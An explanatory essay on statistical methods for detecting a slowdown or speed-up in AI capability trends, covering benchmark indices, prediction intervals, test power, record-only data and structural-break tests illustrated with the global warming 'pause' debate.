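# Statistical tests for a change in the rate of AI progress

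## Trends, breaks and the two ways to be wrong

Researchers track AI progress by testing each new model, plotting its score against its release date and drawing a line through the points. A test for a change in the rate of progress is a rule for deciding whether one straight line still fits those points or the slope has changed. This is hard to decide because only a few models set a new record in any year, they come at irregular intervals, and every score has some measurement error. Most published tests are for an acceleration, but the same mathematics applies to a slowdown.

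The question of whether the rate of AI progress has changed tends to come up when a new model disappoints. On 7 October 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scores 150.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines the results of many tests and is produced by the research group Epoch AI. The previous record, set by GPT-5 in August, was 150.0, so the record had risen by 0.3 points in two months. The line that Epoch AI later fitted to the record-setting models rises by 2.4 points over the same period, and GPT-5 Pro sits about two points below it. Progress had not slowed, although anyone looking at the chart that October could reasonably have concluded that it had. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.1 in November and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 155.1 in December, which put the record back on the line.

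### The measures

The simplest measure is accuracy on a benchmark, the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so the curve has to flatten near the top even if models keep improving. A slowdown in raw accuracy may be due only to this limit.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a time horizon instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR runs the model six times on each of its software tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The estimates for strong models are imprecise because long tasks are scarce. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026)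 gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

A capability index such as the ECI puts many benchmarks on one scale. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. The index can therefore use hard benchmarks to measure progress once models are close to the top score on easy ones, but its unit has no everyday meaning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps its own version, the AECI, which includes internal results.

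Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is an input to progress, so a break in compute can occur without a break in ability, or the reverse.

### Slope, scatter and the logarithmic scale

The trend line is the straight line that best fits a measure against release date. For model *i*, released at time *t*,

$$y_i = a + b\,t_i + e_i$$

where *b* is the slope and *e* is the model's distance from the line. Epoch AI's slope is 14 index points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 6 for the models without that ability. The slope ratio, new slope over old, is therefore about 2.3. Scatter is the typical size of *e*. For the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's table it comes to about 1.2 points. At 14 points a year that is one month of progress, so a model can look a month early or a month late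 for no reason worth explaining.

Steady exponential growth makes a straight line only on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling has the same height. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's time-horizon method to WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning programming tasks, using a language model to estimate how long the tasks take humans. The horizon rises from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 (June 2023) to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On an ordinary axis, the first doubling adds 24 minutes and the last adds 19 hours, so the early points look flat and the curve seems to take off at the end even if the growth rate is constant.

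An increase from 24 minutes to 38 hours in 32 months is about six and a half doublings, or one every 4.9 months. The line through all ten record-setting models gives a doubling time of 4.8 months. Doubling time is the inverse of the slope, so 4.8 months per doubling is 2.5 doublings a year, and halving the slope would raise the doubling time to 9.6 months. For METR's own tasks, METR (2026) reports a doubling time of around seven months between 2019 and 2025, and notes that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included.

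ECI scores don't need a log transform, because item-response theory already puts them on a scale where progress has been roughly linear. The trend's slope is in points per year, and it has no doubling time.

Whether a straight line is the right shape is an empirical question, and the choice of axis can create a break or hide one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a human between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps and look the same size on the chart. If that is right, a model series whose underlying ability improved at a constant rate would show a fast-growing horizon through the easy range and then appear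 to slow down. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result affects how to interpret a bend in the line.

### A low point, a level shift and a change of slope

A model that scores below the line may be a single low point, with *a* and *b* unchanged and an unusually negative *e*. It may also be the first sign of a break, a date when the level or slope of the trend changes. A level shift moves the whole line up or down by a fixed amount. When the slope changes, the new line starts at the old one and moves further from it every month.

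If a trend rises 14 points a year, a downward shift of 2 points puts every later model about 2 points below the old line, a permanent delay of about seven weeks. If the slope halves instead, the shortfall is 2 points after three and a half months and 7 points after a year. A model released three and a half months after the suspected break and scoring 2 points low therefore fits a one-off low score, a shift and a halved slope equally well. Telling them apart requires scores from later models, which would return to the old line in the first case, stay about 2 points below it in the second, and fall increasingly far below it in the third.

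A low point can also come from a fault in the index, so an apparent stall may disappear in the next version. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported that GPT-6 Astra performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In its figures of 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) puts Astra 6 points ahead. The most likely reason for the difference is a change of index version, since dprkay (2026) complains in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, that earlier versions gave "clearly silly scores" to new releases, including GPT-6 Astra.

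Level and slope can change together, and the estimate of each depends on whether the analyst allows for a change in the other. Epoch AI's lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models are already 4.7 points apart in September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. That jump equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, and it is separate from the steeper slope that follows. An analyst who fitted one continuous bent line to the same points would have to treat the jump as extra slope. The same issue affects the AECI, where METR found that the pace roughly doubled. When dprkay refitted the scores with both a jump and a new slope, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. The refit is informal, and dprkay allows that the pattern may be noise, but it shows how much one modelling choice can change the estimate. If the jump is downward, leaving it out of the model makes a one-off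 setback look like a lasting slowdown.

### Two kinds of interval

A confidence interval is a range of values for an estimated quantity, calculated so that if the whole exercise were repeated many times, a stated share of the ranges would contain the true value. The WeirdML doubling time of 4.8 months, for example, has a range of 3.8 to 5.8. The 90% confidence interval for GPT-5 Pro's ECI score is 148.9 to 152.5. The trend line was at 152.4 on the model's release date, so measurement error alone could just about explain why the score was below the trend.

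A prediction interval is a range for one new measurement, assuming the old trend continues. It has to account for uncertainty about where the trend line is and how far a single model strays from it. Epoch AI refits the trend on 500 random resamples of the data (a bootstrap), then adds the scatter of models around each refitted line. For early October 2025, the 90% prediction interval ran from about 150 to 156, and GPT-5 Pro was inside it, near the bottom.

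People often judge a new model against the trend line's confidence interval when they need the prediction interval, and so they see slowdowns that didn't happen. With 13 models and a scatter of 1.2 points, the height of the line in the middle of the series is uncertain by only about ±0.6 points, but seven of the 13 models lie further from the line than that.

### False alarms and misses

Suppose an analyst announces a slowdown whenever a new record-setting model falls below the lower edge of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval. The analyst can be wrong by announcing a slowdown when the rate of progress hasn't changed, or by not announcing one when progress has slowed.

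The interval leaves out 5% of outcomes at each end, so if the trend continues, one model in twenty will still fall below it. That 5% is the false-alarm rate. The significance level is the false-alarm rate an analyst agrees in advance to tolerate, and a result is "significant" if it passes the threshold set by that level. The rate applies to each test, so checking the chart after every release makes at least one false alarm more likely. Over 13 releases, if the errors are independent, the chance is 49%.

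Power is the probability of an alarm when a change of a given size is real. A test may have excellent power against a complete stop and almost none against a 10% slowdown. If the pace on the ECI had halved on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the last record in Epoch AI's table, the slower trend would have reached 165.5 by 10 December, against 169.1 on the old trend. The lower edge of the prediction interval for that date is also 165.5, so a record-setting model typical of the slower trend would have an even chance of falling below it. The rule's power six months after the pace halved would therefore be about 50%.

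In the first three months, the power would have been zero. Epoch AI fits its line to a record-only series, which keeps only models that beat every earlier one, so the next point had to exceed Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5. The lower edge of the interval did not reach that score until 17 September, so before then no new record, however small the gain, could have triggered the alarm. The rule could not detect a complete halt at all, because a halt would produce no new records to test.

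Raising the alarm threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. Reducing both at once requires more models, more time or less scatter.

### Why "no significant slowdown" can mean very little

The more likely a test is to detect a slowdown, the more strongly a null result counts against one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the pace of progress has halved, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate then finds no change. If the test had 90% power to detect a halving, the probability of a halving drops to about 10%. With 50% power it drops only to 34%, and with 10% power it drops to 49%, so the test barely changes the estimate.

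Low power weakens positive results as well. The same person should put the probability of a slowdown at 95% after an alarm from the test with 90% power, but at only 67% after an alarm from the test with 10% power, because a third of that test's alarms are false.

The problem arose in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which examined four measures of progress by comparing how well different curves predicted later data. Three of them showed a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, built from version 2 of WeirdML, showed none, and a single straight line fitted it best. Progress on WeirdML may not have accelerated because the benchmark allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not aimed at. But Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which it says limited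 its power to detect a break. The result is consistent with either explanation, so it does not show that progress in this domain held steady.

A confidence interval on the slope ratio is more informative than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". Suppose one analysis gives an interval of 0.4 to 1.3 and another gives 0.9 to 1.1. Both intervals include 1, so neither shows a significant change, but only the first is compatible with progress at less than half its former speed.

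## How many models and months a slowdown takes to show

Suppose the time horizon of the best AI models has been doubling every 4 months and then starts doubling every 8. How long would the measurements take to show the change? A slowdown of this size could result from slower growth in computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats the growth of time horizons as a product of computing power and better algorithms, and in its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

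### The calculation with everything known

In the easiest version of the problem, the analyst knows the old trend exactly and the date of the break. The models' distances from the trend line are independent of one another, each with a standard deviation of *s*.

A doubling time of 4 months is a slope of 0.25 doublings a month, and 8 months is 0.125. The change in slope, *D*, is therefore −0.125 doublings a month. If *r* is a model's distance from the old line, extended past the break, then for a model released *t* months after the break

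$$r_i = D\,t_i + e_i$$

The least-squares estimate of *D*, and its standard error (the typical size of the error in that estimate), are

$$\hat D = \frac{\sum t_i r_i}{\sum t_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat D) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum t_i^2}}$$

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a change is significant when its estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The estimate varies by about one standard error around the true value, so a true change of exactly 1.96 standard errors would be detected only half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) derives the same figure for experiments in general.

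If *s* = 0.5 doublings, a typical model is about 40% above the line or 30% below it. For 80% power, the square root of the sum of squared times must be at least 2.8 × 0.5 / 0.125 = 11.2, so the sum must be at least about 125. With quarterly releases, nine months is enough, because the sum is then 3² + 6² + 9² = 126. With monthly releases, the sum is 91 after six months and 140 after seven. With releases every two months, it is 120 after eight months, which gives 78% power, and 220 after ten, which gives 96%.

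A scatter of half a doubling may be too low for the strongest models. Cotra's range for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, so the table also includes a scatter of one doubling. The table shows the months needed for 80% power. Where it gives two figures, the first gives only 78 or 79% power.

| Change in doubling time | Scatter (doublings) | Monthly releases | Every two months | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
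| 4 to 8 months | 0.5 | 7 | 8–10 | 9 |
| 4 to 8 months | 1 | 11 | 14 | 15–18 |
| 4 to 5 months | 0.5 | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| 4 to 2 months, or growth stops | 0.5 | 4–5 | 6 | 6 |

The last row combines two cases because the test depends only on the size of *D*. Shortening the doubling time from 4 months to 2 adds 0.25 doublings a month, and stopping progress altogether removes 0.25. Halving the pace removes only 0.125, so it is harder to detect than doubling the pace, even though both change the doubling time by a factor of two.

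These waiting times are for one test on a date chosen in advance. An analyst who tests sooner will usually miss a slowdown, and will overestimate it if the test does detect one. Four months after the break, with two models released, the test has a 20% chance of detecting a halved pace. The estimated loss of slope must be at least 0.22 doublings a month to be significant at that point, so a significant result implies a new doubling time of 32 months or more, even if the true one is 8 months.

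### Why months matter more than models

If releases come every *h* months for *T* months, there are about *T*/*h* of them, and the average value of *t*² is about *T*²/3. The sum of squares is therefore about *T*³/3*h*. Setting that equal to the required value gives the wait:

$$T \approx (3h)^{1/3}\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{|D|}\right)^{2/3}$$

In the worked case, the approximate wait is 7.2 months with monthly releases, 9.1 with releases every two months and 10.4 with quarterly releases. The exact quarterly figure is shorter because the third release arrives on the last day of the period, when it is most useful. The wait grows with the cube root of the gap between releases, so tripling the gap lengthens the wait by 44%, and halving the wait would require releases eight times as often.

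A slowdown takes months to show because the old and new trend lines separate slowly. A model released one month after the break is expected to fall 0.125 doublings below the old line, which is small compared with a scatter of 0.5. After nine months the expected shortfall is 1.1 doublings. In the quarterly series, the third release, at nine months, provides 64% of the information. Fifty models released one month after the break would provide about as much information as two models, one released at three months and the other at six.

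*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reports that METR's original study, which covered 2019 to 2025, labelled 15 models as state of the art, or roughly one every five months. At that spacing, two releases after the break, at five and ten months, would be enough for 80% power. Two are enough here only because the analyst already knows the old trend line and the scatter around it.

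Scatter has a larger effect than spacing. The wait is proportional to scatter to the power 2/3, so doubling the scatter lengthens the wait by 59%. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, derived the same exponent for measurements of ozone and ultraviolet radiation. Their formula has 3.3 where this one has 2.8 because they required a 90% chance of detecting the trend. They found that with monthly noise of 10%, a trend of 5% per decade takes about 16 years to detect.

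### What a single low result can prove

If the old trend line is known and models scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the 95% prediction interval for one new model extends 0.98 doublings either side of the line. For example, if the line predicts a time horizon of 16 hours, anything from about 8 to 32 hours is consistent with the old trend.

A single model released four months after the pace halved has a 17% chance of falling outside that interval. The chance is about even at eight months and reaches 80% only after 11 months. By then, several other models would normally be available, so the analyst would have no reason to rely on just one.

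Suppose a model falls exactly one doubling below trend four months after the suspected break. That result is about 4.5 times as probable if the pace has halved as if it hasn't changed. Someone who gave a halving a 10% chance beforehand should now give it 33%. If the same result comes after only two months, the ratio is 2.4 and the probability rises to 21%. The earlier result is weaker evidence because a halved pace has had less time to produce a shortfall that large.

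Even if progress stopped completely, the expected score would take 3.9 months to reach the lower edge of the interval. A model that scores below the interval sooner than that is lower than a complete stop would put it on average, so a one-off setback, a level shift or a faulty measurement deserves at least as much suspicion as a change of slope.

A single result can be much stronger evidence against a theory that made a bold prediction. When METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, its time horizon at 80% reliability was 25 minutes. In *tdko's shortform*, the forum user tdko took this as strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in the forecast *AI 2027*, which reached 4 hours by the end of the year. Getting from 25 minutes to 4 hours would take 3.3 doublings in less than five months, and a gap that large is far outside ordinary scatter. But the argument also depended on tdko's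 guess that GPT-5 would be the biggest release of the year, which no measurement of GPT-5 could confirm. A halved pace differs from the old trend by only half a doubling after four months, so a single result can't provide comparably strong evidence of a slowdown.

### When the old trend is itself an estimate

In practice the analyst has to estimate the old line from a limited number of earlier models. If the estimated slope is wrong, the gap between the extended line and the true trend grows every month, just as the gap caused by a real slowdown would.

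Suppose there are two years of two-monthly releases before the break, or 13 models, with the same scatter of 0.5. Ten months after the break, the power to detect a halved pace is 58%, compared with 96% when the old line is known. It passes 80% after 14 months. With only one year of history, or seven models, reaching 80% takes about two and a half years. WeirdML has a similarly short baseline from before reasoning models, and a long run of later results can't fully make up for that.

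Allowing for a jump in level at the break also delays detection. Even when the old line is known, an analyst who estimates both a jump and a new slope has 75% power after 14 months and 90% after 16, compared with 8 to 10 months for a slope change alone. In a long series, the wait is 59% longer. Weatherhead and colleagues found the same increase for a jump halfway through an environmental record, such as one caused by replacing an instrument. The faster test, which estimates only the slope change, is safe only if there was no jump. Having to search for the date of the break requires still more evidence.

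The shape of the old trend may be uncertain too. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several curves to METR's results and extrapolates them. The straight line on a logarithmic scale reaches a time horizon of one month in September 2028, on average, and a quadratic curve reaches it in November 2027. If horizons keep growing at a constant rate, an analyst who had used the quadratic as the baseline would see a slowdown that an analyst using the straight line would not.

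### Errors that neighbouring models share

So far each model's error has been independent. If a model that scores too high tends to have neighbours that also score too high, a run of releases contains less information than its length suggests. The usual measure is the correlation *φ* between one error and the next. In a long series, *N* correlated measurements are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1-\varphi}{1+\varphi}$$

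independent ones. At *φ* = 0.5, twelve releases are worth four. Weatherhead and colleagues show that the wait grows by the cube root of the inverse ratio, which at *φ* = 0.5 is 44%. Their 16-year wait becomes 23 years.

The loss is smaller in a short series. With a release every two months, a known earlier trend line and *φ* = 0.5, the power after ten months falls from 96% to 78%. False alarms are a bigger problem. If there is no change, an analyst who ignores the correlation and applies the ordinary formula to those five releases will still report one 17% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

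Models released around the same time share some measurement errors because they face the same tasks, and the longest tasks matter most for the newest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines errors in the estimated human time for each task. Correcting for them might cut the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A 30% cut is half a doubling, as large as the scatter assumed above. It would apply to the frontier models together, so testing more models on the same tasks would not average the error out. The uncorrected error also inflates the horizons of the most capable models, so it could hide a slowdown or produce an apparent speed-up.

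The same loss of information occurs when measuring a single model. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if METR's repeated runs of a model on one task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. Repeating a task therefore usually gives the same result as the first attempt, so six runs on one task provide much less information than one run on each of six tasks.

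### Deviations that never fade

All these versions of the test assume that models scatter around a fixed line, so a model that falls below the line is little help in predicting where a much later model will be. But technological setbacks may persist. If a failed research programme delays the field by three months, later models may all be three months late, which is a level shift.

A random walk with drift describes this second possibility. Each value is the previous value plus a constant amount of growth, *μ*, plus a random shock:

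$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The shocks add up. The series has no tendency to return to its former path, so it can stay above or below that path for years without any change in *μ*.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this model on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. For each one they pretended to stand at a past date, estimated the rate of improvement from the preceding few years, and forecast the later costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The random walk forecast better on average than a fixed trend line, especially over short periods. If *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shock, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift, the expected squared error *τ* years ahead is

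$$E[\mathcal{E}^2] = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from new shocks accumulating, and the second from not knowing the drift exactly. The real errors grew with time in about this way, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond had to let neighbouring shocks be positively correlated to match the observed errors.

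Accumulating shocks make a slowdown much harder to detect. If the analyst again knows the old drift and the break date, and the shocks between releases two months apart have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the power to detect a halved pace is only 20% after ten months and takes more than five years to reach 80%. The best estimate of the new drift uses only the first and last values, because the values in between add no information about it. More frequent releases therefore don't help, since the shocks accumulate over time regardless of how often models are released. Halving the size of the shocks would cut the wait for 80% power to 16 months.

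The past data may do little to show whether deviations from the trend are independent or follow a random walk. If an analyst fits a straight line to 13 two-monthly releases from this random walk, the typical scatter around it is half a doubling, the same as in the independent case. The random walk would differ in the order of its deviations, which stay on one side of the line for long stretches, but 13 points contain few such stretches. Farmer and Lafond had the same trouble with cost series that were often only 15 or 20 points long. Most were too short for the standard tests that distinguish a random walk from a fixed trend.

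If the series is a random walk, an analyst who applies the independent-error test after ten months will find a significant change 57% of the time even when the drift hasn't changed. Half of those false alarms will be slowdowns and half speed-ups. *Naturally Trendy* (Cohn and Lins, 2005) describes the same problem in records of river flow and air temperature. People rarely argue about the size of a trend, but its statistical significance depends on subjective assumptions about the process that generated the data.

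Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies which improve faster have larger shocks. On average the yearly shock is about three quarters of the yearly improvement. With that ratio, the calculation above gives about 18 years to detect a halved pace, whatever the original pace was. The time varies widely between technologies. A halving would take about 7 years to detect for transistor costs, which fell steadily, and about 70 for solar panels.

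Those waits don't apply directly to AI, because the data are yearly costs and even the fastest-improving technology among them, DNA sequencing, improved at less than half the rate of a quantity that doubles every 4 months. Some of the scatter in AI scores is also measurement error, which doesn't carry over to the next model tested. GPT-5 Pro's low score on the ECI, for example, had no lasting effect on the trend. A realistic statistical model would include both temporary and lasting errors, and the wait would depend on the mixture. It could be anywhere from ten months to five years, and an analyst who quotes ten months is assuming that setbacks don't last.

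### What a list of records leaves out

The power calculation also assumes that the data include every model released after the break. Many series include only models that set a record. Epoch AI describes this as the default in its own earlier analyses and in METR's, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extrapolates from models chosen in the same way. After a slowdown, more models fail to set a record and are left out, so the first visible sign is a longer gap between points. The data also lack the low scores that would have given the test its power.

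Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, worked out how often records occur in a series that rises steadily with independent noise. Their exact result is for noise with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail. If *c* is the rise from one release to the next, in units of the distribution's scale, the long-run share of releases that set a record is

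$$p = 1 - e^{-c}$$

If a model is released every two months and the scatter is half a doubling, a 4-month doubling time makes *c* about 1.28, so 72% of releases are records. With an 8-month doubling time, 47% are. In the first year after the doubling time changes from 4 to 8 months, the expected number of records is about 3.0, compared with 4.3 on the old trend. The yearly count varies by chance by about one in either direction, so a year of counting records is a poor test for whether the pace has halved.

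The records that remain also overstate the trend. A model usually needs some luck as well as ability to set a record, and it needs more luck when progress is slow. In this example, the average record is 0.13 doublings above the true trend before the break and 0.29 above it once the slower pace is established. This increase hides about six weeks' worth of the slowdown.

If progress stopped completely, measurement error alone would still produce new records. Six equally capable models released over the following year would break the record 1.4 times on average. The gaps between records would then lengthen without limit. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, notes that the average waiting time between records is infinite in a series with independent noise and no upward trend.

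Record-only series are better suited to finding speed-ups than slowdowns, even apart from the difference in the size of *D*, because they omit fewer releases when progress is faster. If the doubling time fell from 4 months to 2, 92% of releases would set records and stay in the series.

The forum post *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here* fitted trends to METR's data after removing every model that had not advanced the time horizon. A reader asked for a test of a suspected slowdown after o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The filtered data are poorly suited to this test because the filter would remove any disappointing models released since then.

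A gap on the chart may mean that no model beat the record, or that METR hadn't tested the one that did. METR warns that its published horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and skips some releases. In its May 2026 update, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement.

Epoch AI also prepared its data in three other ways. The first uses the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether or not they set records, so weak models stay in the data and a slowdown can appear as low points. The second carries the best available score forward each day, so a gap between records appears as a flat stretch. The third draws a straight line between consecutive records, so that a burst of releases doesn't look like faster progress. The second and third produce 365 values a year, but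 nearly all of them are copied from or interpolated between the scores of a few models, so the sample for the power calculation is still those few models.

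## Testing for a break at an unknown date: the global temperature record

The waiting times above apply when the analyst knows the date of the break. In practice, an analyst sees the points on a chart bend around a certain date and then tests that date. Because the data suggested the date, an ordinary test will report a break too often. Econometricians have developed tests that account for choosing the date from the data, and climate scientists have used them in two long arguments, first over whether global warming had slowed down and then over whether it had sped up.

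The temperature record has annual averages going back to 1850, which makes it much longer than any measure of AI progress. Since about 1970 these averages have risen by a little under 0.02 °C a year, with a scatter of about 0.1 °C, so a single year can easily be five or six years ahead of or behind the trend. The alleged slowdown was a "pause" in warming that began in 1998 or 2001, depending on the account. More than two hundred articles in the climate literature discussed it, according to Risbey (2018). The alleged speed-up is a "surge" since about 2013.

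### When the date is known

The Chow test, from 1960, is for a date fixed in advance. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lectures, gives the steps. The analyst fits one line to all *n* points and adds up the squared distances from it, which gives SSE₀. Fitting separate lines before and after the date gives a second sum, SSE₁. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

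$$F = \frac{(\mathrm{SSE}_0 - \mathrm{SSE}_1)/k}{\mathrm{SSE}_1/(n-m)}$$

Here *k* is the number of extra coefficients and *m* is the total number in the larger model. Two separate lines have four coefficients and one line has two, so *k* = 2. If only one coefficient changes, *F* is the square of the estimated change measured in standard errors, so the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors becomes a threshold of 3.84 for *F*.

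Getting *k* wrong can make noise look like a significant change. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, fitted two separate lines to the British temperature record HadCRUT, with a break at 2001. The slopes look very different, and the difference is significant in a simple comparison. But the second line also starts at a new level. When the Chow test allows for both changes, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed) is 0.064 for HadCRUT and 0.295 for the American NOAA record. When they required the two lines to meet in 2001, none of the five records they used reached even 80% confidence in a change of slope.

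### The price of searching

If the date is unknown, the analyst can calculate *F* for every possible date and keep the largest value. This is the Quandt–Andrews or sup-F test ("sup" for supremum, the largest value). The largest of many values is naturally bigger than a typical one, so the threshold has to rise. The standard figures are in Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, which corrects a table from 1993. These are the thresholds for a change in one coefficient, when the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data:

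| False-alarm rate | Date known | Date searched for |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.69 | 7.12 |
| 5% | 3.79 | 8.68 |
| 1% | 6.63 | 12.16 |

The table comes from simulations, so it gives 3.79 where the exact value is 3.84. If a long series had no break, an analyst who searched it for the best break date and then applied the known-date threshold would still find one about 40% of the time.

The 5% threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.95 standard errors, so for 80% power the true change must be about 3.8 standard errors instead of 2.8. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a given slowdown then takes roughly 22% longer, which is a fairly modest increase. Searching a narrower range of dates reduces it. If the analyst has a reason to consider only the middle fifth of the series, the threshold falls to 6.40 on the squared scale, or about 2.53 standard errors, but that reason must come from outside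 the data. For AI, the arrival of the first reasoning models in September 2024 might qualify, but only if the analyst would have picked that date without seeing the scores.

Andrews's thresholds assume a long series and can be badly wrong for a short one. Hansen tested for a break in a model of US economic growth with seven coefficients, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The statistic was 27, just above the 1% threshold of 26.72, and the standard theory gave a p-value of 0.008. Hansen then generated artificial data sets with no break, ran the same search on each, and counted how often the statistic was at least as large as the one from the real data. The p-value rose to 0.106, even though the series had about 200 quarters of data, far more observations than any series of AI models. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that the standard thresholds also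 perform poorly when the explanatory variables are highly persistent or the size of the errors varies. They too recommend simulated thresholds.

Another reason to simulate the threshold is that the theory behind Andrews's table assumes the explanatory variable fluctuates around a fixed level, whereas a calendar date only increases. For a trend in temperature or AI ability, the simulated series should have the same dates and the same kind of noise as the real data.

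Even when a break is real, its date may be very uncertain. The best-fitting date for a break in Hansen's growth model was the last quarter of 1980. One standard method gives a 90% confidence interval of three years around that date. Another, designed for small breaks, gives an interval from 1981 to 2011, which leaves out the best-fitting date.

The sup-F test isn't always the most powerful choice either. The manual for the statistics program Stata describes much more powerful tests, which combine the results from all the candidate dates instead of keeping only the largest. The test that takes a simple average of the results is best for small changes.

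### How the choice of years made a pause

The pause in warming looked convincing because people chose the years after seeing the temperatures. In the HadCRUT record, the trend was 0.0172 °C a year from 1972 to 2000 and 0.0030 °C a year from 2001 to 2014, a drop of 83%. If someone had picked those 14 years at random, there would have been less than a 2% chance of a trend that low under steady warming.

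But nobody chose the years 2001 to 2014 at random. Rahmstorf and colleagues simulated 10,000 temperature series, each 43 years long with no change in the trend, and looked for any 14-year stretch that warmed as slowly as that period. They found at least one in 31% of the series. With NASA's record, which shows more warming in recent years, the figure was 73%. For an alternative pause from 2000 to 2012, it was 96%, so a stretch that slow was very likely to appear even under steady warming.

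They compare the mistake to testing a pair of dice. Two ones on the first roll are some evidence that the dice are loaded, but two ones after many rolls are not, because anyone who keeps rolling will get them eventually.

The simulations' assumptions favored finding a pause. They used independent noise and treated the 14-year length as given, although people had also chosen that length because it gave a low trend. A claim that AI progress has slowed "since the last big release" has the same selection problem, because people are inclined to start from an unusually good model, and progress after it will tend to look slow.

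### Several breaks, and lines that meet

A long series may have more than one break. Trying every combination of dates soon becomes impractical, because the number of regressions grows with each additional break. The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a faster algorithm. It calculates the squared error for every possible segment once, which takes about *n*² steps for a series of *n* observations, and then finds the combination of segments that covers the series with the smallest total error. One can also find one break, split the series there, and test each part separately. Hansen suggests that someone who cares only about the current trend should keep splitting and testing the most recent part.

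These methods can fit separate lines or lines that meet. The second option is segmented regression, also called joinpoint regression. With one break at date *τ*, the expected value is

$$E[y_t] = \begin{cases} a + b_1 t, & t \le \tau \\ a + b_1\tau + b_2(t-\tau), & t > \tau \end{cases}$$

Epoch AI fitted this form to the ECI. For temperature, the form has a physical argument behind it. Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell (2015), in *Change points of global temperature*, point out that a change in greenhouse gases or other influences can alter the rate of warming at once but can't instantly alter the temperature, because the planet takes time to warm. AI has no such constraint, so joined lines can hide a jump.

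Extra breaks always improve the fit, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding them. Two common rules charge for each additional parameter:

$$\mathrm{AIC} = -2\ln L + 2p, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = -2\ln L + p\ln N$$

*L* is the likelihood (the probability of the data under the fitted model), *p* is the number of parameters, and *N* is the number of data points. The preferred model is the one with the lowest total. A joined break adds two parameters, a date and a new slope, which increases the AIC penalty by 4 however long the series is. The BIC penalty increases by 10.3 with 174 years of temperatures but only 5.1 with 13 AI models.

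These penalties are roughly comparable to the *F* thresholds for one coefficient. AIC's penalty of 4 is close to the threshold for a known date, so an analyst who uses AIC to search for a break will often find one that isn't there. In a short series, BIC's penalty is also much lower than the sup-F threshold of 8.68. Both criteria rank models, and neither has a fixed false-alarm rate. An analyst who reports a break selected by BIC should also report how often BIC selects one in simulated data that has no break.

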